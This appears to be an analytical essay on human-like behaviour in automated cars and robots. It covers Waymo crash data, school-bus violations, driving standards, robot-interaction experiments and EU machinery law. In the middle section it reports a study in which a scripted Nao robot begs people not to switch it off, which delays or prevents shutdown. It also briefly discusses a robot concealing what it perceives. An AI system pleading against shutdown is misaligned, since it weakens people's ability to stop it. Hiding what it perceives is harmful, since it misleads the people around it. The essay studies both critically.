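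They then compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles driven by people in the same urban areas, excluding motorways. The rates below are crashes per million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo's rate as a multiple of the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hit the car in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
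| Hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Involving a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

(The two rear-end rows cover crashes between two vehicles.)

Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 13 times, compared with about 22 times expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, the difference could be due to chance. But the upper end of the interval is only 3% above the human rate, so these figures make it unlikely that Waymo's caution makes other drivers hit its cars much more often. The row on cyclists is based on three crashes, too few to show much.

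The other driver hit Waymo's car in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes. That share is high mainly because Waymo's cars so rarely hit the car in front, which they did only twice. Someone who looked only at those 15 crashes might think the cars were provoking people, so the older impression is easy to understand.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint on automated driving systems (ADS), Jang (2026) finds the same pattern across all the companies that file reports. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. Because Jang's method doesn't need mileage data, it can include companies that don't publish theirs, but it can't show whether automated cars crash more or less often overall.

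Waymo's own findings are consistent with those of the insurers' institute. Its peer-reviewed 2025 study, by Kusano and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles. According to Jang, the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where drivers have to judge one another's intentions. A company analysis published in June (Waymo, 2026) extended the comparison to more than 220 million miles and reported 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, and 94% fewer with a serious or fatal injury. The second figure amounts to 47 fewer crashes, which implies about three crashes, compared with about 50 expected from the human benchmark.

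### What a crash report can't say about cause

A crash report gives the positions of the cars but contains no reliable information about what the driver behind expected. The company that runs the automated car writes the description of the crash. Jang used a language model to work out from these descriptions which car hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car hit the other car, but the model's answer matched in only 7 of them. Jang therefore relied on the recorded contact points.

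Abrupt braking could distort Jang's ratio. If automated cars brake so suddenly that more people run into them, their driving will look better than it is, because each extra hit from behind lowers the share of rear-end crashes in which they hit the car in front. Jang checked for this and found that automated cars were stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This is only weak reassurance, because a car that brakes hard for no visible reason may still be moving when the car behind reaches it.

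In other kinds of crash, automated cars were stationary far more often than human-driven cars in the same position. When two vehicles going the same way scraped sides, the automated car was stationary in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human drivers. It may have detected the other car approaching and stopped in time to reduce the impact, or it may have stopped where other drivers didn't expect it to. The records fit both explanations, which have opposite implications for how the car should drive.

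The comparison with human drivers also has gaps. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and nobody has published the mileage needed to adjust for this. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so there were fewer people who could be injured.

Crash rates also leave out problems that don't end in a crash. A car that waits 21 seconds at a junction delays everyone behind it, and one of those drivers may take a risk later. A low crash rate also can't show whether human-like driving would have done better or worse, because Waymo's cars differ from human drivers in many other ways, such as never drinking, looking at phones or getting tired. A proper test would compare two versions of the software on the same streets, one of which yields more readily than the other.

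### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo has changed how its cars drive without publishing such a test. In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the cars were setting off the moment a light turned green and had been making illegal U-turns. The company said that overly passive cars disrupted traffic, and that it needed them to be "confidently assertive" to run a larger service in a city as busy as San Francisco.

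This argument is reasonable for some of the behaviour. A car that edges forward at a four-way stop shows other drivers that it is about to go, so it is more legible as well as quicker. Setting off promptly helps the driver behind, who was about to do the same. An illegal U-turn has neither benefit. People do make them, but other drivers don't expect them, so a car that copies the habit is harder to predict.

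Teoh and colleagues' figures stop at the end of 2024, before these reports. Waymo's own figures run to March 2026, and more than three-quarters of the miles in them came after 2024, so a large rise in injuries would probably be visible. A small rise could easily be missed in the total, especially as the company was expanding into new areas at the same time.

### The stopped school buses

American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. The rule is both law and custom, and children rely on it when they cross the road.

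The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of Waymo on 17 October 2025 after a media report that one of its cars had failed to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus (NHTSA, 2025). By December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had listed 19 such incidents and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils were travelling. NHTSA asked the company whether it would comply with that request and whether it planned a recall.

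Waymo did not agree to suspend its service. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that on 5 December the company announced a voluntary recall, which for these cars means a software update, and said it believed recent fixes were sufficient. It formally notified NHTSA on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, which Waymo said it had already updated by 17 November.

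The violations continued, and in January 2026 *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported a total of 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but has no enforcement power, opened its own inquiry on 23 January.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the sequence of events in one such failure on 12 January.

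1. An empty Waymo car approached a bus that was picking up pupils on the other side of an undivided road. It was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to a human assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals.
4. Another car overtook the Waymo car and passed the bus.
5. The assistant answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

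Nobody was hurt. The software had acted correctly until a person intervened, and five human drivers also passed the bus. The Board's account is preliminary and gives no probable cause for this incident or the others.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query* into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to investigate whether a recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Opening a query doesn't mean NHTSA has found that the repair failed.

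Waymo has also said that none of the Austin incidents involved a collision, that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, and that they do this better than human drivers. The last claim may be true, but checking it would require knowing how many school buses the cars met and how many they passed illegally, along with the same two numbers for human drivers on the same roads.

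No investigator has linked the defect to the cars' new assertiveness, although both stories date from the same months. According to NHTSA, a car with the defect may slow or stop for the bus and then go past it. A car that had learned to go round obstacles as impatient drivers do would behave like that, but so would one that couldn't tell whether the lights were flashing.

Either way, the case for following custom doesn't hold around the buses. Edging forward works among adult drivers because each can see the other's move and give way. A seven-year-old in front of a bus isn't negotiating with drivers in this way, and she can predict the traffic only if every car follows the rule.

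### Telling a pedestrian that the car will stop

An approaching car can signal to pedestrians through its movement or with a light or display on its body.

A car can show that it is going to stop by slowing early, which needs no new equipment. Suppose a car doing 30 miles per hour is going to stop at a crossing. If it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it starts to slow 45 metres away. If it brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, it can wait until it is 15 metres away. Gentle braking lets a pedestrian who is watching for the car to slow know 2.2 seconds earlier that it will stop, but the car also reaches the crossing 2.2 seconds later. Each extra second of notice therefore delays the car by a second, unless the pedestrian uses the notice to cross sooner and the car never has to stop completely.

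Displays can give notice without that delay. Designers have proposed strips of light, symbols and written messages, which researchers call *external human–machine interfaces*. But people must notice them and know what they mean, and on a crowded pavement several people may each think the message is for them. A display that invites someone to walk is riskier than one that only shows that the car is stopping, because traffic in the next lane may not stop.

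In 2021 Dey and colleagues compared the two methods. Participants judged whether they would cross in front of an automated car that slowed in different ways, with or without a display showing that it would yield. The display made people more willing to cross, mainly when the car was slow enough not to be an obvious threat but fast enough that it might not stop. When the display and the movement contradicted each other, people relied on the movement.

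It is sensible for pedestrians to rely more on a car's movement than on its display, because a car that is still coming fast can kill them whatever the display shows. A display therefore can't make up for late braking. It can make a pedestrian more confident for a second or two in the middle of a stop, when the car's movement already partly shows that it is stopping. Participants in an experiment know that no car will hit them, so their answers may be a weaker guide to what they would do at a real kerb.

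### The careful and competent driver

Regulators who want automated cars to drive as well as people have to specify which drivers they mean. Teoh and colleagues point out that their figures for human drivers include drunk, distracted and aggressive ones, and that having a lower crash rate than this group doesn't make a car "safe".

The United Kingdom chose a stricter comparison. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles designed to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as *careful and competent* human drivers and that they make the roads safer.

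How much stricter this standard is depends on how often careful drivers crash, which can't be determined from the police records. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles in Teoh and colleagues' figures, against an average of 4.06. If careful and competent drivers crashed half as often as the average, Waymo's rate would still be 37% lower than theirs. If they crashed a third as often, the two rates would be nearly equal.

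United Nations rules use almost the same words. Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-like roads, and its guidance quantifies how a competent and careful driver would react. When another car cuts in, this hypothetical driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft of wider rules for automated driving systems that also uses a competent and careful driver as its standard.

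These numbers measure results. The regulation doesn't want the car to wait three-quarters of a second before braking because a person would. It uses the imaginary driver to decide which crashes are avoidable, and then expects the car to avoid them. Its test for a car cutting in is just as indifferent to style. The system must prevent a collision if the intruding car has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds and the time left before impact is more than

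$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

seconds, where $v$ is the closing speed in metres per second and 6 is a firm braking rate. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, this comes to about 1.2 seconds. How the car manages it is up to the manufacturer.

The British standard also sets a level of safety rather than a manner of driving. But the Act also requires an automated vehicle to travel legally, with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, which makes human-like rule-bending harder to defend. The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, asked in 2018 whether automated cars should sometimes be able to mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through a crowd of pedestrians. Some of these actions would be human-like and useful, for instance to let an ambulance through. A car that is never allowed to edge through a crowd could wait indefinitely outside a football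 ground.

A standard based on results can still depend on how the car drives. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to Blad, the company said that the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and that its peer-reviewed model estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. If so, the car's impact had less than a fifth of the energy that the human driver's would have had. But the model assumes that the human driver would have been in the same situation, at the same speed. NHTSA also wants to know how the car was meant to behave near a school at drop-off time. A careful and competent driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a double-parked car might already have slowed to 10 miles per hour.

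These standards therefore describe an ideal human driver, who often differs from the actual drivers around the car. Every human driver who passed the bus in Austin that January morning was behaving in a human-like way, but a careful and competent driver would have stayed behind the stop arm, even with cars going by on both sides.

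## Whether human-like cues help people predict a robot

A car can imitate little about a person except how they drive, but a humanoid robot can also smile, apologise and look people in the eye. Supporters of human-like behaviour expect some of these cues to make the robot easier to predict. In IO+'s *Robots may be better than humans*, the researcher Roesler says that, for this reason, it might not be a bad idea for robots to behave as we do.

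Few experiments directly test whether human-like cues help people predict a robot. Many more measure whether people like or trust it, but people can do both without knowing what it will do next. Suppose a woman cooks beside a robot that hands her knives. She may enjoy working with it and trust it enough to take a knife without checking its grip, but if she is wrong about when it will let go, she may get cut.

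### A kitchen assistant that apologises

Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016), in *Believing in BERT*, asked people in Bristol to choose a kitchen assistant from three candidates. All three were the same humanoid robot, BERT2, which handed over polystyrene eggs and salt for an imaginary omelette. Candidate A was silent and dropped nothing. Candidate B was also silent, but dropped an egg and then tried a different way of handing it over. Candidate C also dropped an egg, but could talk. It asked whether the participant was ready for each item, apologised for the drop with a sad face, and warned that it would try something different.

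| Candidate | Dropped an egg | Spoke and showed regret | Satisfaction (1–5) | Trust (1–5) | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | 2.23 | 2.57 | 6 people |
| B | Yes | No | 2.00 | 2.00 | Nobody |
| C | Yes | Yes | 2.76 | 2.66 | 15 people |

Most participants chose C, although the task took about 50% longer with it. Some thought C had been quicker. They trusted C significantly more than B, which had made the same mistake, but not significantly more than A, which had made none. C's speech and sad face may therefore have made up for the dropped egg.

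The experiment didn't test how well people could predict the robot. One participant said that C's voice had stopped them wondering what would happen next. But C didn't explain in its warning how the next egg would arrive, and Hamacher and colleagues saw tense postures and startled faces with C as well as with B. These observations are tentative because two people who coded a sample of the videos often disagreed.

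C's expressiveness also misled people. One participant thought C looked sad when he didn't give it the job, but C had no programmed reaction at that point. Another told C it had got the job, then chose A in the questionnaire.

C's most useful cue may have been its question, "are you ready for the egg?", because the robot waited for a yes before letting go. A faceless machine with a button could also wait for confirmation, and it wouldn't mishear people, which C did in at least nine of the 21 runs. Because C asked the question, apologised and looked sad, we can't tell from the results which of these made people favour it.

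### The uncanny valley

People may also like a robot less when it looks more human. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people warm to robots as they become more human-like, but feel uneasy about those that are almost human. On a graph of liking against human-likeness, this dip is the *uncanny valley*. He expected liking to rise again as robots became indistinguishable from people.

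One explanation is that the robot's looks clash with its behaviour. A lifelike face leads people to expect human movement, so they find it disturbing if the head turns in jerks. The same movement might not disturb them in a robot with a metal face, because they don't expect it to move like a person. *The inversion effect on the cubic humanness-uncanniness relation in humanlike agents* mentions a possible link between uncanniness and being unable to explain what one sees, which fits this explanation.

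If the account is right, unease could be a sign that a person's predictions are failing. But a robot's appearance alone can disturb people, so a clash with its behaviour can't explain every case. *Understanding the Uncanny* reports an experiment in which 72 people looked at still pictures of 60 robots and humans, and there was a clear uncanny valley. The aversion came from unusual features and from figures that were hard to classify as robot or human.

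Reviews that pool many experiments haven't settled the matter. *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and Macdorman, 2022) included 72 of the 468 studies considered, and reports that researchers still don't agree on the theory or the methods. Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2024) pooled 131 ratings of robots from 49 studies with 3,556 participants. Few of the studies used very human-like robots, so the pooled ratings can't show whether liking falls where Mori expected it to.

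Photographs may also exaggerate the importance of a face. In *Persistence of the uncanny valley*, people met one of two robots in person several times: Geminoid HI-2, an android built to resemble a real person, or Robovie R2, which looks like a machine. They liked Robovie more, and they rated the android only slightly more human-like (2.47 compared with 2.17), a difference that wasn't quite statistically significant.

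These findings are about how much people like a robot, which doesn't always match how well they can predict it. Someone may find an android unsettling even though she knows its three stock phrases by heart, and feel at ease with a friendly-looking robot that she keeps misreading.

### A robot that begs to stay on

A robot's words can also clash with its earlier behaviour. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all students, plan a week and play a question game with the small humanoid Nao. Nao chatted about itself with some participants, joking that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. With the others, it stuck to the task and only recorded their answers. A hidden experimenter chose its replies.

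Afterwards, a voice from a loudspeaker told each participant that they could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao then begged 43 of them not to and said it was scared. Thirteen of those 43 left the robot on, compared with one of the other 42.

The chatty manner made Nao more likeable but had no significant effect on whether people switched it off. It did affect how long they hesitated after hearing the plea. The averages below exclude people who never tried to switch it off.

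| Nao's manner | Hesitation after a plea | Hesitation without a plea |
|---|---|---|
| Chatty | 6.2 s | 5.1 s |
| Machine-like | 14.4 s | 4.3 s |

Horstmann and colleagues suggest that people hesitated longest after the robot had acted in a machine-like way because the impression they had formed of it didn't lead them to expect an emotional plea. But hesitation varied greatly in that group, so a few very slow people may account for much of the difference.

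The people who left Nao on gave reasons including pity, curiosity about what it would do next, and fear of doing something wrong. They had no urgent need to switch it off and might have acted faster if it had been hurting someone. Thirty of the 43 people switched it off despite the plea, but a heavier robot would have a serious fault if even a few people hesitated to stop it in an emergency.

### Following a robot through smoke

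People may also do what a robot tells them in an emergency. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested this with artificial smoke and a fire alarm. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side first led each of the 26 participants to a meeting room, but did this badly for half of them. Georgia Tech's own account, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, describes it going into the wrong room and driving in circles.

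When the alarm went off, participants opened the door and saw smoke and the robot, which was now brightly lit. Its white arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building, and all 26 participants followed the robot instead of heading for the signposted doorway they had come in by.

This is *overtrust*, which means relying on a robot more than its abilities justify. The result is striking, but only 13 of the participants had seen the robot perform badly. Even if one in five such people would refuse to follow it, everyone in a group of 13 would follow it about 5% of the time.

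Smaller follow-up tests brought the total to 42 volunteers. People began to question the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Even when it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people didn't leave the way they had come in, which was safe.

The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure for people who had little time to think. Its authority could have come from its label and its lights, so a robot may not need a human-like face to be overtrusted. People understood its pointing arms, which were a human-like cue, but they wrongly assumed that the robot knew a good way out. The experiment did not compare the robot with a human guide or an illuminated arrow, which people might have followed just as readily.

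Human-like features can add to this trust. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) cites studies in which politeness, human-like faces and speech tended to make people trust robots more. *A study on the influence of service robots’ level of anthropomorphism* compared a human-like robot concierge with a tablet, and people said they were more likely to follow the robot's recommendations. The robot's physical presence may also have contributed to this difference. If people follow a robot's advice more readily but the advice is no better, they will also follow more bad advice.

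### What people assume a robot can see

Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, tested people's predictions directly. Their 155 participants watched videos of the humanoid Pepper facing two baskets, one of which held a ball. Somebody drew a curtain in front of the robot and silently moved the ball to the other basket. A voice then asked Pepper where the ball was, and an eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms participants looked at before either moved. Participants who thought Pepper had seen the move should look at the arm nearer the ball's new location.

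With a blackout curtain, 11 of the 13 people who looked at an arm in advance expected Pepper to point to the old place, as a person would. With a transparent curtain, only 6 of 10 expected it to know the new one, little better than guessing. When the baskets made distinctive noises behind the blackout curtain, all eight people who looked in advance apparently expected Pepper to work out from the sounds where the ball was. (The article names the wrong arm when it reports this result, but its interpretation is clear.)

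People therefore assumed the robot had quite sophisticated, human-like hearing, but they were less sure about its sight. These assumptions would mislead them if the robot's senses differed from theirs. In another test, Pepper either pointed correctly despite the blackout curtain or failed to point correctly with the transparent one. Only 26% of people's first predictions were right, which is worse than guessing. After they had seen the robot answer once, 64% of their predictions were right, rising to between 69% and 75% in the next three rounds.

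Telling people about Pepper's senses beforehand seemed less effective. Those who read a description on the screen made correct predictions 63% of the time, compared with 44% for those who didn't, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The 74 predictions were too few to rule out a benefit, since a reliable test for a gain of that size would need about 100 in each group. The description did help significantly when it said that the robot could see through the blackout curtain.

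Thellman and Ziemke used only Pepper, so they can't show whether its human shape caused people's assumptions. They think people would make similar assumptions about other robots. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) cites evidence that people attribute more mental capacities to robots that look more human, although the relationship may not be linear. Many of those studies asked people directly whether a robot had a mind, which can miss assumptions people make without thinking.

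### The same explanations for robots and people

The mistakes about Pepper don't mean that people reason about robots in a peculiar way. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, showed 90 students pictures of either a woman or a humanoid robot doing eight things in a kitchen, such as mopping the floor, burning a cake or lying about having cooked dinner. The students rated how intentional each action was and how plausible they found seven kinds of explanation for it.

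The students' judgments of the woman and the robot were largely similar, with some systematic differences over whether goals or lasting traits explained the behaviour. The students also agreed with one another about the robot nearly as much as about the woman. This agreement doesn't show that their explanations of the robot's behaviour were accurate, because the robot had only posed for the pictures and there was no hidden reason for them to get right.

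The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting the *intentional stance*. A person works out what an agent wants and believes, and expects it to act accordingly. This can work for a robot, but only if the person correctly judges what it believes. When Pepper answered a question about the ball, people could see what it was trying to do but misjudged what it knew.

A designer could prevent such mistakes by making a robot's senses more like a person's. *A visual perceptual perspective on gaze in social robotics* proposes basing a robot's perception of gaze on the limits of human vision. While looking one person in the eye, such a robot might notice somebody at the edge of its view turning her head but miss somebody who moved only her eyes. People could then rely on their ordinary sense of what others notice.

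But the robot would have to give up abilities that might prevent accidents. A designer could instead let it see everything but make it act as if it saw only what a person would. People would then predict its actions better in ordinary use but would be wrong about what it recorded, which is the hidden state deception that worries Danaher.

### A display of the robot's plan

Wortham's alternative is to show people what the control software is doing. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested this with a small tracked robot that searched an enclosed area for humans. The robot had six priorities, including avoiding obstacles, protecting its motors and "sleeping" to save power. A screen displayed its plan and highlighted the active parts, without explaining them.

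In one experiment, 45 people watched a video of the robot, and in another, 55 visitors to a science centre watched the robot live. About half the people in each experiment could also see the display. All the participants then described what the robot was doing and why, and a researcher who didn't know which of them had seen the display marked their answers out of 6.

| | Video only | Video and display | Live robot only | Live robot and display |
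|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average mark for accuracy | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |

The display nearly doubled the accuracy of people's mental models in both experiments. But the second row shows that people can't always judge their own understanding. About two-thirds of those who saw only the video thought they understood the robot's objective, although their answers earned less than a third of the marks.

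Many people who saw the display still misunderstood what the robot was doing. Even some with degrees in science or engineering thought it was mapping the room or looking for certain colours, and one had wondered whether it was about to throw something into a bucket.

Among people who watched the video, more of those who saw the display said that the robot was thinking, although Wortham and colleagues had expected the display to discourage people from describing the robot in human terms. The difference was only just significant, and with the live robot it was smaller and not significant. The researchers suggest that people were surprised by how many steps it took to cross a room. So people can anthropomorphise a robot more and understand it better at the same time.

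The researchers asked about the robot's purpose and the reasons for its behaviour, not about its next move. Someone who knows the robot is looking for humans should be better at guessing where it will go, but the researchers didn't test this.

Speech could give the same information to a nurse who is too busy to look at a screen. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot say aloud which behaviour it had selected, and found that this improved understanding about as much as the display did. Although speech is a human-like signal, the robot used it here to report what its software was doing. Candidate C's apology was also spoken, but it suggested regret and gave people much less information about what would happen next.

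### Which cues inform, and whom

A cue helps people predict a robot only if it varies with what the robot will do. Suppose a robot is equally likely to reach for a cup or a glass. It looks at the cup before 90% of its reaches for the cup and before 10% of its reaches for the glass. By Bayes' rule, somebody who sees it look at the cup should expect it to take the cup with probability

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

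If it smiles before every reach, the smile leaves her at 50%, however much she likes it.

People usually don't know how reliably a robot's cues predict its actions, so they tend to rely on what they have learned from other people. Suppose a robot reaches for a cup and a glass equally often, and turns its head to aim its cameras. It looks at the cup before 60% of its reaches for the cup and 40% of its reaches for the glass. A person who sees it look at the cup will be 90% sure, from her experience with people, that it is going for the cup, but she will be right only 60% of the time. She would have been right 50% of the time without the glance, so it makes her predictions slightly more accurate but leaves her far too confident.

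By this test, the smooth hand movements in Huber's handover experiment are good cues because they are part of the action that people need to predict. A question such as candidate C's is also a good cue if the robot waits for the answer. Eyes that don't show where the cameras are pointing, such as those painted on a delivery robot, are among the worst cues. An expression of regret or fear may make people more forgiving, but it is a poor guide to the robot's next move unless the software also changes what the robot does when it shows that expression.

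Misleading cues are worse for a visitor who meets a robot once, because she has no time to correct her first impression. Trained workers can observe the robot repeatedly, as the people watching Pepper did, and replace some of their human assumptions with what they have seen. But Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson report in *Robot transparency* that even designers have difficulty working out what their own robots are doing just by observing them. A display of the robot's plan would therefore be useful to workers too, probably with more detail than a visitor would need.

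Some evidence suggests that a robot's human-like manner affects how older people perceive it more than what they accomplish with it. In *A Study on the Effectiveness of IT Application Education for Older Adults*, a humanoid robot used several teaching styles to show older adults how to use software. The style affected how familiar, human and emotional the robot seemed, but not how effective the participants thought the teaching was or how well they performed.

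A human-like manner could also make people less honest with a robot. Hamacher and colleagues raise the case of a robot that checks whether an older person has taken her medicine. If she doesn't want to disappoint it, she may say yes when she hasn't, like the participant who told candidate C that it had the job. The robot would then base its next decision on false information, and she might be no better at predicting what it does.

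Less is known about children. *Examining the influence of the domestic social robot anthropomorphism* reports that very human-like robots can make them uncomfortable, but this finding is about whether children like a robot, not whether they can predict it. Children also watched the searching robot at the science centre, but Wortham and colleagues published only the adults' answers. Thellman and Ziemke's participants were in their mid-twenties on average, so their results can't show how quickly a six-year-old would learn that a robot with eyes hadn't seen her.

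## What the law requires robots to communicate

A manufacturer who knows which cues help people predict a robot may still leave them out if they cost money and no rule requires them. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, comes close to requiring them. It sets the health and safety requirements that machinery must meet before anyone can sell it there, and it applies from 20 January 2027.

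Section 1.1.6(g) of Annex III to the EU Machinery Regulation covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such a machine to respond to people appropriately, for example with words, gestures, facial expressions or body movement. The machine must also communicate its plans, "such as what it is going to do and why", in a way operators can understand.

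Researchers describe transparency in almost the same words as the law. According to *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024), recent work holds that a robot's transparency should cover what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. But the legal duty is much narrower than this wording suggests.

### Who gets an explanation

The Annex defines an operator as someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. A nurse who sends a robot to fetch linen is presumably operating it, so the robot should tell her its plans. A patient it passes in the corridor isn't an operator, so this requirement doesn't cover the patient.

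The term "exposed person", which means anyone wholly or partly in a danger zone, could have covered the patient. The Annex uses it in its rules on starting a machine. If the operator can't check that the danger zone is empty, and the machine can't block its own start while somebody is there, it must give an audible or visible warning first. Exposed persons must then have time to leave or to stop the machine from starting. The patient may therefore get a warning, but section 1.1.6(g) doesn't entitle her to a reason for the machine's actions.

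Other wording does a little more for bystanders. The duty to respond appropriately refers to "people", not only operators, and section 1.3.7 requires manufacturers to consider dangerous contact and psychological stress where people share a space with a machine without working with it. Neither provision specifies what the machine must communicate to them.

### An ergonomic principle with exceptions

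The duty to communicate is one of several ergonomic principles, along with leaving the operator enough room to move and not making her work at the machine's pace. Manufacturers must take these principles into account when they reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress. This part of the law therefore reflects only one of the ethical reasons for making robots understandable, which is that unpredictable machines are stressful. It wasn't written to help people object to a robot's plan or find out who is responsible for an accident.

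The words "such as" weaken the requirement further. Facial expressions are only an example of how a robot might respond, so a robot without a face can comply. "What it is going to do and why" is also only an example, so a manufacturer could argue that operators are at ease with a robot that announces its next move without giving a reason.

The manufacturer's own risk assessment determines which requirements apply, and a requirement applies only if the machine presents the corresponding hazard. If the state of the art makes an objective in the Annex impossible to meet, the manufacturer must design the machine to approach it as far as possible.

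It's also unclear which robots count as self-evolving, because the Regulation doesn't define the term. A robot that keeps learning on the ward clearly qualifies. A manufacturer might argue that the term excludes a robot whose neural network stopped learning at the factory, although a nurse could find that robot just as hard to predict. The Regulation also excludes motor vehicles, which have their own rules, and household appliances that fall under EU law on electrical or radio equipment. Some home robots may count as such appliances.

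Of the four positions, the duty lends most support to human-like behaviour, since its examples include gestures and facial expressions. It doesn't require a robot to make clear that it is a machine, as critics of human-like design would want. The duty also allows a robot to put the best action first, because the robot doesn't have to choose a plan that people expect. The hospital robot that knows the lift has been repaired could take it, as long as it told the porter why.

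### A space the robot may not leave

For someone walking past a robot, a limit on where it can go may be more useful than an explanation. Under section 1.2.1, a self-evolving machine's control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". If a factory marks that space on the floor, a visitor can stay out of it without understanding the robot. But the section doesn't require anyone to mark the space, and people learn little from the limit when the robot's space is an entire hospital.

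The limit on tasks restricts robots that put the best action first. If the manufacturer of EthEl, the imaginary care robot, defined its task as fetching drinks, EthEl couldn't fetch a nurse for a resident in distress, however good its reasons, unless the manufacturer had also included that in the task. Alaieri and Vellino proposed fixed limits of this kind.

The same section forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes itself while learning. This creates a difficulty for those who want robots to learn ethics by trial and error among people. A robot could still learn by trial and error which jokes a resident likes, but not how hard to grip her arm.

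Section 1.2.1 also requires manufacturers to enable recording of how software-based safety systems make safety-related decisions, and to keep the data for a year. These records might reveal why a robot failed to stop. But they exist only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies, so the section doesn't give an injured patient access to them.

### The 2026 changes to the AI Act

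The EU's AI Act classes some AI in machines as high-risk, such as a vision system that detects people so that the machine can stop. Manufacturers of these machines would have had to comply with both the AI Act and the overlapping Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026. Only a few provisions of the AI Act now apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

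*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the amendments to the Machinery Regulation, which change Articles 8, 20 and 47 but not section 1.1.6(g) or the January 2027 date. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French occupational risk body, gave the same date in August 2026 and reported that there were still no harmonised standards on AI under the Regulation. Harmonised standards are official technical standards that manufacturers can follow to be presumed compliant. Manufacturers may therefore have to start explaining their robots' plans in January 2027 without an official standard for what makes an explanation comprehensible.

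The requirements due by 2028 could help, since the AI Act's own requirements address unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency. But the new requirements will cover only high-risk AI, and the Omnibus narrows that category. AI whose sole purpose is to assist users doesn't perform a safety function, so a program that only explains the robot's plans might not be covered unless its failure would endanger somebody.

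### Levels of transparency

IEEE 7001, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is meant to grade how transparent a robot is, using levels that IEEE (2021) describes as measurable and testable. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) sets out the draft, which has separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. Two of them, simplified here for robots, show how the scales differ.

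| Level | Users get | Accident investigators get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
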